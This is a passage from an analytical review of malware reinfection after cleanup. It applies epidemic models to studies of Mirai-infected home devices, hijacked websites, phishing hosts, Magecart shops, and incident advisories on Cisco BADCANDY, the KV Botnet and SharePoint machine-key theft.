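In the SIRS model, the 88% of customers with no further detected infection give a rough estimate of the immune share, p, and the later reinfections give an immunity-loss rate, ω, of about 1% a month. Both figures are for households rather than devices, so a customer who replaced an infected camera with another vulnerable one would count as reinfected once the new camera was infected, even though that camera had never had the malware before.

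### What could imitate immunity

Çetin and colleagues are confident that the low reinfection rate is real but say they have no good explanation for it. A restart explains why an infection ends, but not why the device isn't infected again. The mix of devices doesn't explain it either, because the 36% they could identify were much like those in an earlier worldwide study of Mirai.

Missed detections could make an infected customer look clean. Ordinary Mirai would be hard to miss for five months, because an infected device sending 100 probes a second to random addresses would reach a darknet of this size about every two and a half minutes. But another kind of malware might have taken over the device without leaving Mirai's mark. The researchers could not rule this out, though they thought it unlikely because the amount of Mirai traffic in the darknet stayed roughly constant and the customers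 they had counted as clean did not reappear in the other two records.

A later trial, *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021), counted customers as infected if their connection scanned a darknet at all, whether or not the scans carried Mirai's signature. Of the 45 interviewed customers who had received no notice, 23 (51%) were clean after two weeks. This is lower than the earlier 74%, perhaps partly because the test was stricter. But far fewer would have been clean if every vulnerable device were reinfected within an hour, so missed detections of other malware are unlikely to explain most of the gap between expected and observed reinfection.

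Disconnected devices are a better explanation for the quarantined customers. Of the 97 customers in the five-month follow-up, 42 told the provider they had disconnected a device. An unplugged camera and a camera with a new password would both appear clean. Only 3 of the 40 customers who received an email mentioned disconnecting anything, yet 77% of that group were clean. Customers who received no notice had even less reason to unplug a device. However, the researchers followed those groups for only five weeks, so nobody knows whether they would have stayed clean for five months.

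About a third of quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera. They took longer to get rid of the infection, but about 90% were clean within two weeks, the same share as among the other customers. Nearly half of those who mentioned a scanner had also disconnected a device.

A router reset that closed open ports could have protected devices that kept their factory passwords. But the original notice, which all 97 customers received, did not mention the router by name, so it is unclear how many reset it.

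Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, studied closed ports across 342 internet providers in 83 countries between 2016 and 2020. The number of exposed ports for Telnet (remote login) and FTP (file transfer) fell at more than three quarters of the providers, but these reductions had no significant effect on the number of Mirai infections. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because by 2018 Mirai was spreading mainly through devices' web pages, according to Çetin and colleagues, and the port counts did not cover those. The data are also totals for whole providers, so we can't tell from them what happened in one home after a cleanup.

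Some devices may have been exposed only briefly. Çetin and colleagues give the example of a storage unit that is infected with Mirai on a friend's network and then taken home, where it still has its old password but attackers can no longer reach it. This explanation would fit the many infections that lasted less than an hour, and it doesn't require the owner to know about them.

Repeated short exposures can't explain the five-month result, though. A device as vulnerable as the longest-lasting storage unit would have a hazard of 1.1% a month only if it were reachable for about 30 seconds a month. More likely, nearly all the customers no longer had a vulnerable device that attackers could reach, and a few later reconnected or bought one. Why so many exposures ended for good is still unexplained.

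The low rate also doesn't show that the first infection lowered anyone's risk. Suppose the provider had three million customers and 6,580 of them caught Mirai in ten and a half months, ten times the 658 addresses Shadowserver reported. The average customer's risk would then be about 0.02% a month, one fiftieth of the rate among the 97. This comparison doesn't give the relative susceptibility, σ, because most customers probably had no vulnerable device.

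### Never cleaned, or cleaned and reinfected

The distinction between a continuing infection and a new one mattered even more in an earlier study, *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers between April and October 2017. Of these customers, 275 had Mirai, and most of the others had malware on Windows PCs. The researchers counted a customer as still infected if the same malware reappeared within 30 days of release from quarantine, and as cleaned up and then reinfected if it reappeared later.

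| Outcome | First quarantine | Second quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,208 | 303 |
| Cleaned and not seen again | 830 (69%) | 148 (49%) |
| Cleaned, then reinfected | 51 (4%) | 13 (4%) |
| Still infected | 327 (27%) | 142 (47%) |

The study's best-known figures cover only customers who released themselves. Of these, 71% had cleaned up in their first quarantine and 48% in their second. Both figures include customers who later caught the malware again (36 after the first quarantine and 9 after the second). Among customers released by staff, the first-quarantine cleanup rate was only slightly higher, at 75%, although staff could ask for proof such as a virus scan.

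Everyone in a second quarantine had already failed to remove the malware or had caught it again, so that group probably contained more people with stubborn infections or little technical skill. The fall from 71% to 48% therefore doesn't show that people stopped trying. Some customers did seem to learn how to get out without cleaning up. Among those who released themselves from a second quarantine, the median time there was under four hours for those who remained infected and about eight hours for those who cleaned up.

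Few of the returns count as reinfections. The median gap between two quarantines was four days, and about 70% of the customers who came back did so within ten days. With a cut-off of 20 days, 16% of the returns count as reinfections. The share falls to 13% at 30 days and 7% at 40.

A four-day gap probably means different things for different malware. On a PC, it suggests that part of the malware survived the cleanup, or that the PC was switched off for a while. With Mirai, the device may have been reinfected within minutes of the customer restarting it. If all 327 customers in the "still infected" row had cleaned up and been reinfected, the reinfection share would be 31% instead of 4%. The true share must be between these two figures, but it can't be narrowed down from the records.

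Some customers cleaned the wrong device. One disconnected an internet camera when the infection was on a video recorder, and he ended up in quarantine again. This looks like a failed cleanup or a quick reinfection in the data, but in the models the recorder never left the infected compartment.

Among customers who got through the first 30 days, the later reinfection rate resembles the one in the Mirai study. Of the 881 customers the researchers counted as cleaned in the first quarantine, 51 (5.8%) caught the same malware again. That is about 1.3% a month if quarantines were spread evenly over the period and monitoring continued until the end of December. The agreement is limited evidence because the two studies overlap in time and may have used the same provider, as their quarantine rules and number of approved websites match. The 2018 study may also have missed some reinfections, because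 it relied on Shadowserver alone, which on a typical day reported only about a tenth of the Mirai infections visible in the darknet.

### Which steps close the way in

Neither study recorded exactly what each customer had done. Rodríguez and colleagues asked customers directly. Their trial, in May and June 2019, covered 177 customers with Mirai-type infections at a Dutch provider and its subsidiary. They had planned three equal groups, but a mail server fault meant 43 customers never received their email and joined the group with no immediate notice. That left 59 in quarantine, 16 with an email and 102 with no immediate notice.

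Two weeks later, the researchers interviewed 95 of the customers by phone, including 50 who had received a notice. Of those 50, 12 (24%) said they had taken all five advised steps, and 46 (92%) had taken at least one.

| Advised step | Customers who reported it (of 50) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the connected devices | 46 | None on its own |
| Change the device's password | 24 | Closes the way in to malware that guesses passwords |
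| Restart the device | 26 | Removes Mirai but leaves the way in open |
| Reset the router to factory settings | 26 | Can close ports that expose other devices, and can clear the router |
| Change the router's password | 22 | Protects the router |

The 92% overstates how many customers protected themselves, because ten of the 46 only identified their devices. Of the 50 customers, 35 (70%) changed the device's password or reset the router, either of which could prevent reinfection. Since one effective step can be enough, this 70% is a better estimate of the immune share than the 24% who did everything. However, these actions were self-reported, and some may have missed the infected device.

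The right cleanup step also depends on how the malware got in. Of the 95 people interviewed, 33 said the infected device was a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. A new version of Mirai was attacking Domoticz, a home automation program that often runs on these computers, through a flaw that let it bypass the login. Owners needed a software update, which the notice didn't mention.

Software updates may explain a small share of the cleanups among customers who received no notice. Eight of the 45 interviewed customers in that group said they had updated their software, and some had noticed that a security update was available for Domoticz. Such an update can fix the hole that let the malware in, even if the owner never learns of the infection. But most of the customers in the group who got clean reported taking none of the five steps.

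After two weeks, 43 of the 50 customers who received a notice were clean (86%), compared with 23 of the 45 who did not (51%). The researchers estimate that taking all the steps raised the probability of cleanup by 32%, but this result is only weakly significant. They also report that competing malware lowered the probability by 54%. Part of that effect follows from their definitions, because they detected competing malware by its scanning and also counted any scanning as a failed cleanup. They don't report a separate reinfection rate.

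Customers' accounts of what they did can also be inaccurate. For *A Visit to the Crime Scene*, Bouwmeester (2020) stayed on the phone while 17 Mirai-infected customers of the Dutch provider KPN worked through the five steps. Only six completed all five. Nine believed that restarting the router was the same as resetting it to factory settings. Others failed to change the infected device's password, and four customers found no password setting.

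Within about two months, Bouwmeester recorded three failed cleanups and five reinfections among the 17. The reinfection rate was therefore 29%, compared with 5% over five months in the earlier study. The sample is tiny, and the studies counted reinfections differently. Çetin and colleagues treated every sighting during the 35 days as the original infection, so they would not have counted many of Bouwmeester's reinfections. His result suggests that quick reinfections happen in homes and that the 5% figure excludes them.

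More recent work has moved away from quarantine. A Japanese web service lets people check their own connection for infected or vulnerable devices. *am I infected?* reports on 76,733 users between February and June 2022, of whom 89 had an infected device and 293 a vulnerable one. Of the 26 users with infected devices who returned for another check, 24 (92%) had improved, compared with 51 of the 95 returning users with vulnerable devices (54%). This suggests that removing malware is easier than fixing vulnerabilities, although fewer than a third of these users came back, and they were probably the most motivated.

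*Am I Infected?* (2025), a later paper on the same service, argues that such checks can support cleanup without involving any particular internet provider. A repeat check that looks for both malware and vulnerabilities could also help measure immunity, because it can distinguish a customer who only restarted a camera from one who made it safe.

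## Observation at scale: websites and home devices compromised again

An internet provider can follow a few hundred customers, but Google scans the web and can record repeat break-ins at hundreds of thousands of sites. In *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), Li, Ho and colleagues from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, used such records to study 760,935 website hijackings between July 2014 and June 2015. Two systems detected the hijackings. Safe Browsing looks for pages that attack visitors' computers, and Search Quality looks for scams and pages that secretly redirect people who arrive from a search.

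Li and colleagues measured each hijacking from the day Google flagged the site until Google found no malicious content left on it. They counted several altered pages on one site as a single hijacking, and malicious content that appeared after the cleanup as a new one. Google confirmed cleanups by scanning the site again, either on its own schedule or after the owner appealed the warning. Owners had resolved 59.5% of the hijackings by the end of the study.

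This definition of cleanup covers only what a visitor can see. Google's scan doesn't reveal whether the owner changed passwords, updated the software or deleted the attacker's backdoor (a hidden program that lets the attacker return). A site that still has a backdoor counts as clean once the malicious pages are gone, so the study's reinfections include relapses.

Attackers hijacked more than 12% of the cleaned sites again within 30 days, but the two systems gave very different figures.

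| | Safe Browsing | Search Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Websites hijacked | 313,190 | 266,742 |
| Hijackings | 336,122 | 424,813 |
| Cleaned sites hijacked again within 30 days | 6.0% | 22.3% |
| Share of these returns within one day | Over 10% | Over 20% |
| Share of these returns within 15 days | 77% | 85% |

Some of the difference may come from how often each system checks. Safe Browsing waits at least 14 days before it automatically scans a flagged site again. If an owner cleans the site on day 3 without appealing and an attacker retakes it on day 8, the scan on day 14 finds malware and the study records one long hijacking. Search Quality checks whenever Google's crawler revisits the page, so it misses fewer short gaps. But if an attacker hid malicious pages from the crawler for a day, Search Quality could record a cleanup and quick reinfection that never happened. The two systems also look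 for different kinds of attack, so the real reinfection rates may differ too.

### Why the early returns matter

For Search Quality, over 20% of the month's reinfections came on the first day and 85% in the first 15 days. If every cleaned site had faced the same constant hazard (0.84% a day, given the 30-day reinfection rate of 22.3%), those shares would have been about 4% and 53%. For Safe Browsing, the actual shares were 10% and 77%, compared with 3% and 51% under a constant hazard.

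Judging by the figures, the hazard of reinfection falls steeply after cleanup. For Search Quality sites, it was about 4.6% on the first day, 1.2% a day over the next two weeks and 0.3% a day for the rest of the month. For Safe Browsing sites, it fell from 0.6% to 0.3% and then 0.1% a day.

The simplest explanation is that the cleaned sites were not all in the same condition. Attackers quickly retake the most exposed ones, and the sites that remain clean are increasingly the safe ones. As an illustration, suppose owners clean 1,000 sites:

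- 40 still have a backdoor, and the attacker returns through it at a hazard of 1 a day.
- 190 have no malware left but still have the original flaw or password, and attackers retake them at a hazard of 0.1 a day.
- 770 are secure.

Nobody measured these group sizes and hazards. They are simply round numbers that come close to the Search Quality results.

| Sites hijacked again, of 1,000 | Search Quality data | Constant hazard | Illustrative mixture |
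|---|---|---|---|
| By day 1 | 45 | 8 | 43 |
| By day 15 | 190 | 119 | 188 |
| By day 30 | 223 | 223 | 221 |
| From day 31 to day 60 | Not reported | 173 | 9 |

The last row is the most useful for planning future cleanups. A hosting company that assumed a constant hazard would expect another 173 hijackings in the second month. Under the mixture, it would expect only nine more among the sites that stayed clean in the first month, because nearly all the vulnerable sites would already have been hijacked again.

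Other explanations fit the data equally well, since the mixture has four adjustable parameters and only three observations to match. For example, attackers might keep trying the sites they know for a few weeks and then lose interest. The hazard would then fall even if every site were still vulnerable to the next attacker. The share of sites that stay clean for a month is therefore an uncertain estimate of the immune share, p.

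Li and colleagues checked whether owners who cleaned up quickly did a worse job. They found almost no correlation (0.07) between how long the first hijacking lasted and whether another followed. Faster cleanup therefore doesn't seem to lower p.

Among sites hijacked more than once, 52.7% tended to take longer to clean up each time, with a median increase of 9.7 days per hijacking, while 36.1% became faster, with a median decrease of 5.0 days. Owners may have grown tired of the work, or the later attacks may have been harder to remove. Either way, a model with one cleanup rate for all infections would underestimate how long repeatedly hijacked sites spend infected.

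### Phishing hosts and the one-week rule

Attackers who imitate banks often put their fake login pages on other people's servers. Moore and Clayton (2009), in *Evil Searching*, studied how often such servers are compromised again. They counted a second compromise only if it came at least a week after the first, because one attacker may put up several pages in quick succession. Clayton (2009), in *Searching for evil, and what we find*, reports that 9% of the sites in that study were compromised again within four weeks and 19% within 24 weeks.

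The one-week rule excludes most of the early repeat hijackings that dominate Google's data. In the illustration above, 221 of the 1,000 sites are hijacked again within 30 days, but only 83 of them between day 7 and day 28. Those 83 are 8% of all sites, close to the 9% for phishing. The 9% and the 22% may therefore reflect similar behaviour counted under different rules, but the match could be a coincidence because the attacks were different and took place several years apart.

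The hazard keeps falling after the first week, from an average of about 0.45% a day in weeks two to four to less than 0.1% a day over the following 20 weeks. Quick relapses can't explain this later decline, so either the sites differed in how vulnerable they were or attackers lost interest in them.

*Evil Searching*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, reports that the new phishing page was in a different directory in 83% of the repeat cases. Moore and Clayton take this as a strong sign that a different attacker had broken in by a different route. If so, these were true reinfections, and closing only the first attacker's way in would not have prevented them.

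Moore and Clayton also found how some attackers chose their targets. Many websites use a program called Webalizer to summarise their visitor logs, and some leave the summaries open to the public. The summaries list the search terms that brought people to the site. On 204 phishing hosts, the terms included what the researchers call "evil" searches. These were searches for software versions with known flaws, for existing phishing pages, or for shells, which are control pages that intruders install to upload files.

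| Phishing hosts | Compromised again within 4 weeks | Within 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9% | 19% |
| Public logs, no evil searches | 14% | 29% |
| Public logs, evil searches | 19% | 48% |

Owners who leave their logs open may be careless about security in general, which would explain why both groups with public logs did worse than average. Such carelessness doesn't explain the difference between 29% and 48%, because both groups had public logs. Timing also connects the searches to the break-ins. In the 25 cases where the researchers had daily logs covering a second compromise, the evil search came on the same day in 20, earlier in four, and afterwards in only one.

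Searches for phishing pages and shells find a site because someone has already broken into it. Of the 204 hosts, 126 had attracted searches for vulnerable software, so the other 78 had attracted only searches for signs of an earlier break-in. For hosts like these 78, the first compromise can raise the risk of another, which would make the relative susceptibility, σ, greater than 1. An owner can remove this extra risk by deleting everything the intruder left behind.

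The study doesn't provide a value for σ, because hosts with evil searches, like the exposed cameras described earlier, may have been at higher risk from the start. Hijacked sites can differ considerably from others. In Li and colleagues' data, among sites whose software Google could identify, 20.4% of the hijacked Search Quality sites ran Joomla, a program for managing website content, compared with 10.7% of a random sample.

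Moore and Clayton found that compromised sites listed on PhishTank, a public register of phishing pages, had a slightly lower rate of repeat compromise than unlisted ones. They conclude that publishing the addresses does more to get sites fixed than to help attackers find them.

### Online shops

Sansec's *Merchants struggle with MageCart reinfections* (2018) reports that one in five compromised online shops were reinfected after cleanup, a frequently quoted figure. Some were infected and cleaned as many as 18 times. Magecart is a collective name for groups that add code to a shop's checkout page to steal card details. Sansec's crawlers found this code on 5,400 shops in three months. On average, the code stayed on a shop for 12.7 days, and reinfections occurred 10.5 days after cleanup.

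If both averages apply to the shops that kept being reinfected, malware was stealing those shops' customers' card details about 55% of the time. A shop with 18 infections in three months was infected about once every five days on average.

Many of these returns were probably relapses. According to Sansec, attackers often leave backdoors and extra administrator accounts, and some add database triggers or hidden scheduled tasks that restore the card-stealing code after the owner deletes it. Sansec also mentions attacks through undisclosed flaws, for which the owner had no patch.

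Sansec sells security products for online shops, so it benefits if cleanup looks difficult. In its short report, it doesn't explain how its crawlers identified a clean shop, or separate relapses from new break-ins. The three-month window also leaves out shops that attackers retook later, so one in five underestimates the share of shops that are eventually reinfected, and 10.5 days underestimates the average time to reinfection.

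Others have since repeated the figure without new evidence. Help Net Security's *1 in 5 merchants compromised by Magecart get reinfected* attributes it to the researcher Willem de Groot. Sansec (2019) reports that the payment card industry's standards council and a retail security group had also quoted it. Sansec describes it there as the share of shops that "eventually" get reinfected, although the original count covered a single quarter.

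### Rival malware on the same device

Several strains of malware may also compete for the same home device, such as a camera or router. Mirai's source code became public in 2016, and other criminals produced their own versions. A typical strain shuts down remote login, which protects the device from other strains. A reboot restores remote login, and the strains can then compete for the device again.

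The simplest model of this competition treats the two strains as SIS infections that share one supply of susceptible hosts:

$$\frac{di_A}{dt} = \beta_A s\, i_A - \gamma_A i_A, \qquad \frac{di_B}{dt} = \beta_B s\, i_B - \gamma_B i_B, \qquad s = 1 - i_A - i_B$$

Each strain holds steady only when the susceptible fraction, s, equals 1 divided by that strain's R0. If the two R0 values differ, s can't equal both values at once, and the strain with the lower R0 dies out. Suppose strain A has an R0 of 3 and strain B has an R0 of 1.5. Strain A settles at two thirds of the cameras, which leaves one third susceptible. Each camera infected with strain B then infects only 0.5 others on average, so strain B dies out.

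Now suppose defenders find a way to remove strain A everywhere and keep it out, but leave the factory passwords unchanged. If strain B arrives again, it can spread until a third of the cameras are infected. A researcher who tracked only strain A would see it disappear for good, as in an SIR outbreak, even though the cameras were still susceptible to other malware.

In *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things* (2020), Griffioen and Doerr observed this competition with 7,500 honeypots, which received 300 million break-in attempts. Mirai chooses its targets with a random number generator whose starting value depends partly on the time. The generator is so weak that the researchers could work out this value from the packets an infected device sent. From it they learned when the infection began, so they could tell a new infection from a continuing one.

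*Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022) gives the full results, from early 2018. The researchers identified 39 strains on 203,920 hosts. On an average day, about 27,200 devices became infected and 26,800 became clean. Of the new infections, 88.5% were on previously infected devices. If the other 11.5% were all first infections, each device had almost nine infections on average. This is strong evidence that many devices followed the SIS model.

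Reinfection took 33 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 103 hours. If all devices shared one constant reinfection rate, the two figures would be equal. A standard deviation three times the mean means that malware reinfected many devices quickly and others only after several days, so a single reinfection rate fits home devices no better than it fits websites.

The average covers only reinfected devices. Griffioen also reports that a large portion never became infected again, and thinks their owners had probably secured them. Some may instead have received a new internet address when they restarted, which would make a reinfected device look like one that had stayed clean.

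These results don't necessarily conflict with the household trial's 5% reinfection figure, because most of the reinfections Griffioen and Doerr saw would have fallen within the 35 days the trial excluded.

Strains with more devices tended to take over rebooted ones sooner, as we would expect if they scan at random. If two strains scan equally fast and one has three times as many devices as the other, the larger should reach a rebooted device first about three quarters of the time. But random scanning doesn't explain why a device's previous strain returned after only 1.5 hours on average. When two strains search at random for similar devices, the average time to reinfection is the same whichever strain gets there first.

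Mirai's password reporting could give the previous strain an advantage. Infected devices send every working password they find to the attacker's server, so an attacker who loses a device can log straight back in. Griffioen suspects that some attackers watched for devices that dropped out and reinfected them at once, but could not confirm this from the outside. If they did, σ would be above 1 for the strain that had the device before. Alternatively, some devices may be especially easy for one strain to find and infect, in which case its first infection was quick too.

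Many strains coexisted, although the simple model predicts that only one would survive. One reason is that they tried different passwords, so they could infect partly different sets of devices. A strain called Masuta added the default password of an old video recorder and grew from 810 to 3,455 devices in Vietnam in one day. Infection also didn't fully lock out other strains. Mirai scans two ports for remote login but closes only one, and 8.9% of infected devices had more than one strain at once.

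Removing one strain from such a device still leaves it infected. In some cases, the malware ended the infection by crashing the device. On one network, devices infected with Masuta restarted after 32 minutes on average, while other strains lasted far longer. A high cleanup rate can therefore reflect how the malware behaves rather than how careful the owners are.

Attackers still widely exploit the default passwords on connected devices that made this cycle possible, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, published almost ten years after the release of Mirai's code. This suggests that cleaned devices can still be reinfected the same way, but the reinfection times from 2018 may no longer hold.

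Griffioen and Doerr also calculated an R0 of 1.0033 and concluded that Mirai and its variants would die out if attackers stopped using their own servers to spread them. The calculation doesn't support this conclusion, because the number of infected devices was already steady. At a steady level, each infection leads to about one more before it ends, whatever R0 is. The cameras with an R0 of 3 would also give a value of about one once two thirds of them were infected. Without the attackers' servers, fewer devices would be infected at first, but each would find more susceptible targets. Whether Mirai would survive depends on how many devices each infected one could take over if all the others were clean, which can't be determined from a count made at the steady level.

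## Case reports: servers and routers retaken after removal or patching

Griffioen suspected that some attackers watched for devices that dropped out of their botnets and retook them, but could not confirm it from network traffic. Government agencies and security companies that respond to break-ins can often learn which flaw the attacker used, what the owner removed and how the attacker returned. One well-documented case can establish that a route back exists, but not how often attackers use it, because responders rarely report how many cleaned hosts stayed clean. Agencies also have more reason to publish a warning when a cleanup fails than when it works.

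### Removing an implant without patching the device

Since October 2023, attackers have been breaking into Cisco network devices through a flaw in the devices' web management page. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the page create an administrator account. The attackers then install BADCANDY, a small program for controlling the device remotely. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, explains in *Don't take BADCANDY from strangers* (2025) that a restart removes BADCANDY but not the flaw. The device therefore becomes susceptible again unless the owner also installs Cisco's patch.

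The attackers typically apply their own patch, which hides the flaw but lasts only until the next restart. An infected device can therefore look immune in a vulnerability scan, so anyone measuring the immune share, p, has to test devices after a restart.

A restart also leaves the attacker's other changes in place. ASD tells owners to look for unfamiliar administrator accounts, some with plausible names such as "cisco_support", and for unknown network tunnels. An attacker with a working account may still be able to log in after the owner installs the patch.

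ASD counted over 400 compromised devices in Australia in late 2023 and fewer than 200 in 2025, a decline of roughly 3% or 4% a month. The count fluctuated, and ASD thinks attackers were probably retaking devices, including some whose owners it had already notified. It also believes that attackers can tell when someone removes BADCANDY and that they then break in again.

The published totals neither confirm nor rule this out. ASD estimates that attackers may have compromised over 400 devices between July and October 2025, of which just over 150 were still compromised at the end of that period. If fewer than 200 were compromised at the start of July, at least half of the 400 were compromised later. These could be new victims, or devices that attackers had held in 2023 and retaken. ASD may have evidence from individual devices, but the advisory doesn't say how many ASD saw infected, clean and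 then infected again.

Quick reinfection wouldn't prove that attackers were watching past victims, either. An attacker who scans every exposed Cisco device once an hour would retake a restarted one within the hour without knowing that it had been infected before. The relative susceptibility, σ, is then 1. It is above 1 if the attacker keeps a list of past victims and checks those more often.

### Routers cleaned by court order

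In December 2023, the FBI got court permission to delete malware from hundreds of American home and office routers. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had joined them into the KV Botnet to disguise where its attacks came from. Nearly all the routers were Cisco and NetGear models too old to receive patches, so the FBI couldn't fix the flaws that had let the group in. Instead, it blocked the routers from communicating with the devices controlling the botnet.

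An owner could undo this protection by restarting the router, which would then be vulnerable to reinfection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The FBI notified the owners, directly or through their internet providers, and urged them to replace the routers.

*KV-botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, explains that the KV malware was held only in memory, so a restart also removed it. Restarting an infected router moves it from I to S, while restarting one that the FBI has protected moves it from R to S. Black Lotus Labs advises owners to restart their routers regularly. Following this advice raises both the cleanup rate and the immunity-loss rate for routers that can't be patched.

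If owners restart their routers at random times, every 90 days on average, about 28% of the protected routers would lose their protection within a month, and about 98% of those still in use would have lost it by November 2024. The court-authorised cleanup therefore fits an SIRS model, with immunity that lasts about three months on average in this example.

In another operation, against the Russian military intelligence botnet Cyclops Blink, US officials removed malware only from the devices that controlled the rest. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*, this disrupted Russian control over thousands of infected devices, but victims still have to fix the vulnerability themselves. The infected devices below the control layer stayed in the infected compartment until their owners cleaned them.

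### Keys that still work after a patch

SharePoint is Microsoft software for sharing documents, and some organisations run it on their own servers. In July 2025, attackers began using two flaws, together known as ToolShell, to take over these servers without logging in. The security company Eye Security scanned more than 23,000 SharePoint servers and found over 400 compromised (*From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation*, 2025).

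Many of the attackers stole the server's machine keys, which are secret codes that the server uses to check whether data is genuine. A stolen key can give an attacker a way back in after the flaw is gone:

1. A SharePoint server sends browsers data about the state of a page and gets it back with the next request. The server signs this data with its machine keys to detect tampering.
2. The attacker breaks in through the flaw and copies the keys.
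3. The administrator installs the patch and deletes the attacker's files. The flaw no longer works, but the keys are the same as before.
4. The attacker signs malicious data with the copied keys. The server accepts the signature and runs the attacker's commands.

Changing the keys and restarting the web server software makes the stolen copies useless. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) calls this step critical after patching. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends changing the keys both before and after patching. The first change shuts out anyone who already has the keys, and the second invalidates any keys stolen between the first change and the patch.

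In July 2026, after attacks through newer SharePoint flaws, CISA (2026) told administrators to find and remove any key-stealing programs before changing the servers' keys, because such programs could steal the new keys too. The Stack's *Sharepoint attacks* also quotes a CISA warning that malicious modules reload when the web server restarts unless someone has removed them from its configuration files.

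A rebuilt server still needs new keys. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Remediation Guide for a Compromised SharePoint Environment related to CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771* tells administrators to patch, change the keys and restart, in that order, even after a rebuild or a restore from backup. A backup made before the break-in can contain the keys that the attacker later stole, even if it contains no malware.

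| What the administrator does | Original flaw | Stolen keys | Malware on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the patch only | Closed | Still work | Still there |
| Deletes the malware only | Open | Still work | Gone |
| Restores a backup from before the break-in | Open until patched | Work if the backup has the same keys | Gone |
| Patches and changes the keys, but misses a key-stealing program | Closed | Old keys fail, but new ones can be stolen | Still there |
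| Removes the malware, patches, changes the keys and restarts | Closed | Useless | Gone |

Only the steps in the last row move the server to R for this attack. If the administrator only patches and deletes the malware, the server looks clean and passes a test for the original flaw, but it is still susceptible to anyone who has the keys.

It is also unclear how well the first patch worked. Microsoft released it on 8 July 2025 and followed it with a more complete one from 19 July. Eye Security says the first patch should have protected servers against the attacks it had seen, but Microsoft says that patch only partially addressed the flaws under attack. An administrator who patched on 8 July may therefore have had less protection than expected, even if nobody had stolen the keys.

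### One intruder's return

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Threat detection for SharePoint vulnerabilities* describes a single SharePoint intrusion. The intruder broke in on 7 July 2025, the day before the first patch, and copied the server's keys and password database early on. Within days, the intruder also moved to a second internet-facing server, which didn't run SharePoint, and set up a backup way in. After almost two weeks without activity, the intruder returned on 28 July, a week after Microsoft released the fuller patches.

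The attackers returned through the second server, so the case doesn't show anyone using stolen keys to retake a patched SharePoint server. The return counts as a relapse if the whole network is treated as one host, but not if each server is a separate host, because the second server had never been clean. Patching SharePoint could not have prevented the return.

The same case gives better evidence about stolen passwords. The intruder used stolen credentials to explore the victims' cloud systems, and the Centre still saw attempts to log in with those credentials after the victims had changed them. An attacker may therefore keep trying old credentials after a cleanup, so changing them matters. The Centre doesn't report the number of attempts.

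The intruder also left no trace of a file that Microsoft had listed as a sign of the attack and that Eye Security's scan had looked for. A scan for that file would have missed this break-in. The count of 400 compromised servers is therefore probably too low, and a server could still be compromised even if a later scan no longer found the file.

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes similar preparations by a group Microsoft calls Storm-2603. To keep access after an administrator closed the original flaw, the group installed a remote-control page, created scheduled tasks and altered the web server to load the attackers' code. A later infection through any of these would be a relapse.

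*Continued Evolution of Persistence Against Cisco Secure Firewall ASA* (2026), an April advisory from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WASOC), reports that CISA and a partner agency had found malware that survived a software upgrade on Cisco firewalls. Attackers had installed it through flaws disclosed in 2025. An upgraded firewall can still be infected even if it is immune to new attacks through those flaws, so counting every upgraded firewall as recovered would overstate the immune share.

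### When a past break-in raises the risk

Stolen keys can push σ above 1, but the result depends on which hosts the cleaned ones are compared with. As an illustration, suppose three SharePoint servers are equally exposed to the internet:

| Server | Hazard of a break-in |
|---|---|
| Never compromised, unpatched | 0.05 a day |
| Never compromised, patched | 0.001 a day |
| Compromised before, then cleaned and patched, with the old keys | 0.011 a day |

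The attacker who stole the keys adds 0.01 a day to the ordinary risk of a patched server. Compared with a patched server that was never compromised, the cleaned and patched server has a σ of 11. Its chance of another break-in within a year is about 98%, while the never-compromised server's chance of a first break-in is 31%. Compared with the unpatched server, its σ is only 0.22, because the patch removed 98% of the risk from attackers without the keys.

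The comparison with the patched server shows the effect of the first break-in alone. The comparison with the unpatched server also includes the benefit of the patch, so an administrator could reasonably conclude from it that the cleanup had worked, even though the server was still eleven times as likely to be compromised as it should be. Changing the keys would return σ to 1 in the first comparison and lower it to 0.02 in the second.

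As with stolen passwords, cleaning other servers wouldn't reduce this extra risk, which can last until the administrator changes the keys. An attacker who watches for restarted devices instead raises σ by reinfecting them quickly, an advantage that disappears once the owner patches the device.

There is strong evidence that attackers steal keys in order to return. Help Net Security's *Another SharePoint RCE exploited* (2026) reports that the security company watchTowr saw attackers doing this on 20 July 2026, hours after the release of exploit code for another SharePoint flaw. But neither watchTowr's observations nor the 2025 cases show how many patched servers attackers retook with stolen keys, so the hazard of 0.01 a day in the example could be far too high or too low.

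The 2026 attacks also show how hosts can lose immunity all at once. Servers that received the full patch in July 2025 but no later updates were all exposed to a different flaw by 14 April 2026, when CISA listed it as exploited. Their protection had lasted at most nine months. Censys found about 1,500 internet-facing, self-hosted SharePoint servers in 2026, but couldn't tell how many had the latest updates.

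### Botnets that come back

When a botnet returns after a takedown, its operators may have retaken the cleaned devices or infected other devices of the same kind. Both can restore the botnet to its former size, but only retaking cleaned devices counts as reinfection.

The KV Botnet's operators immediately tried to rebuild it. Black Lotus Labs thinks the FBI's cleanup began between 6 and 8 December 2023. From 8 to 11 December, the operators' attack server contacted 3,045 devices, whereas the botnet had previously gained about 100 a month. Of these, 2,158 were NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all such firewalls on the internet. Black Lotus Labs infers that the operators were monitoring their devices and noticed them disappearing.

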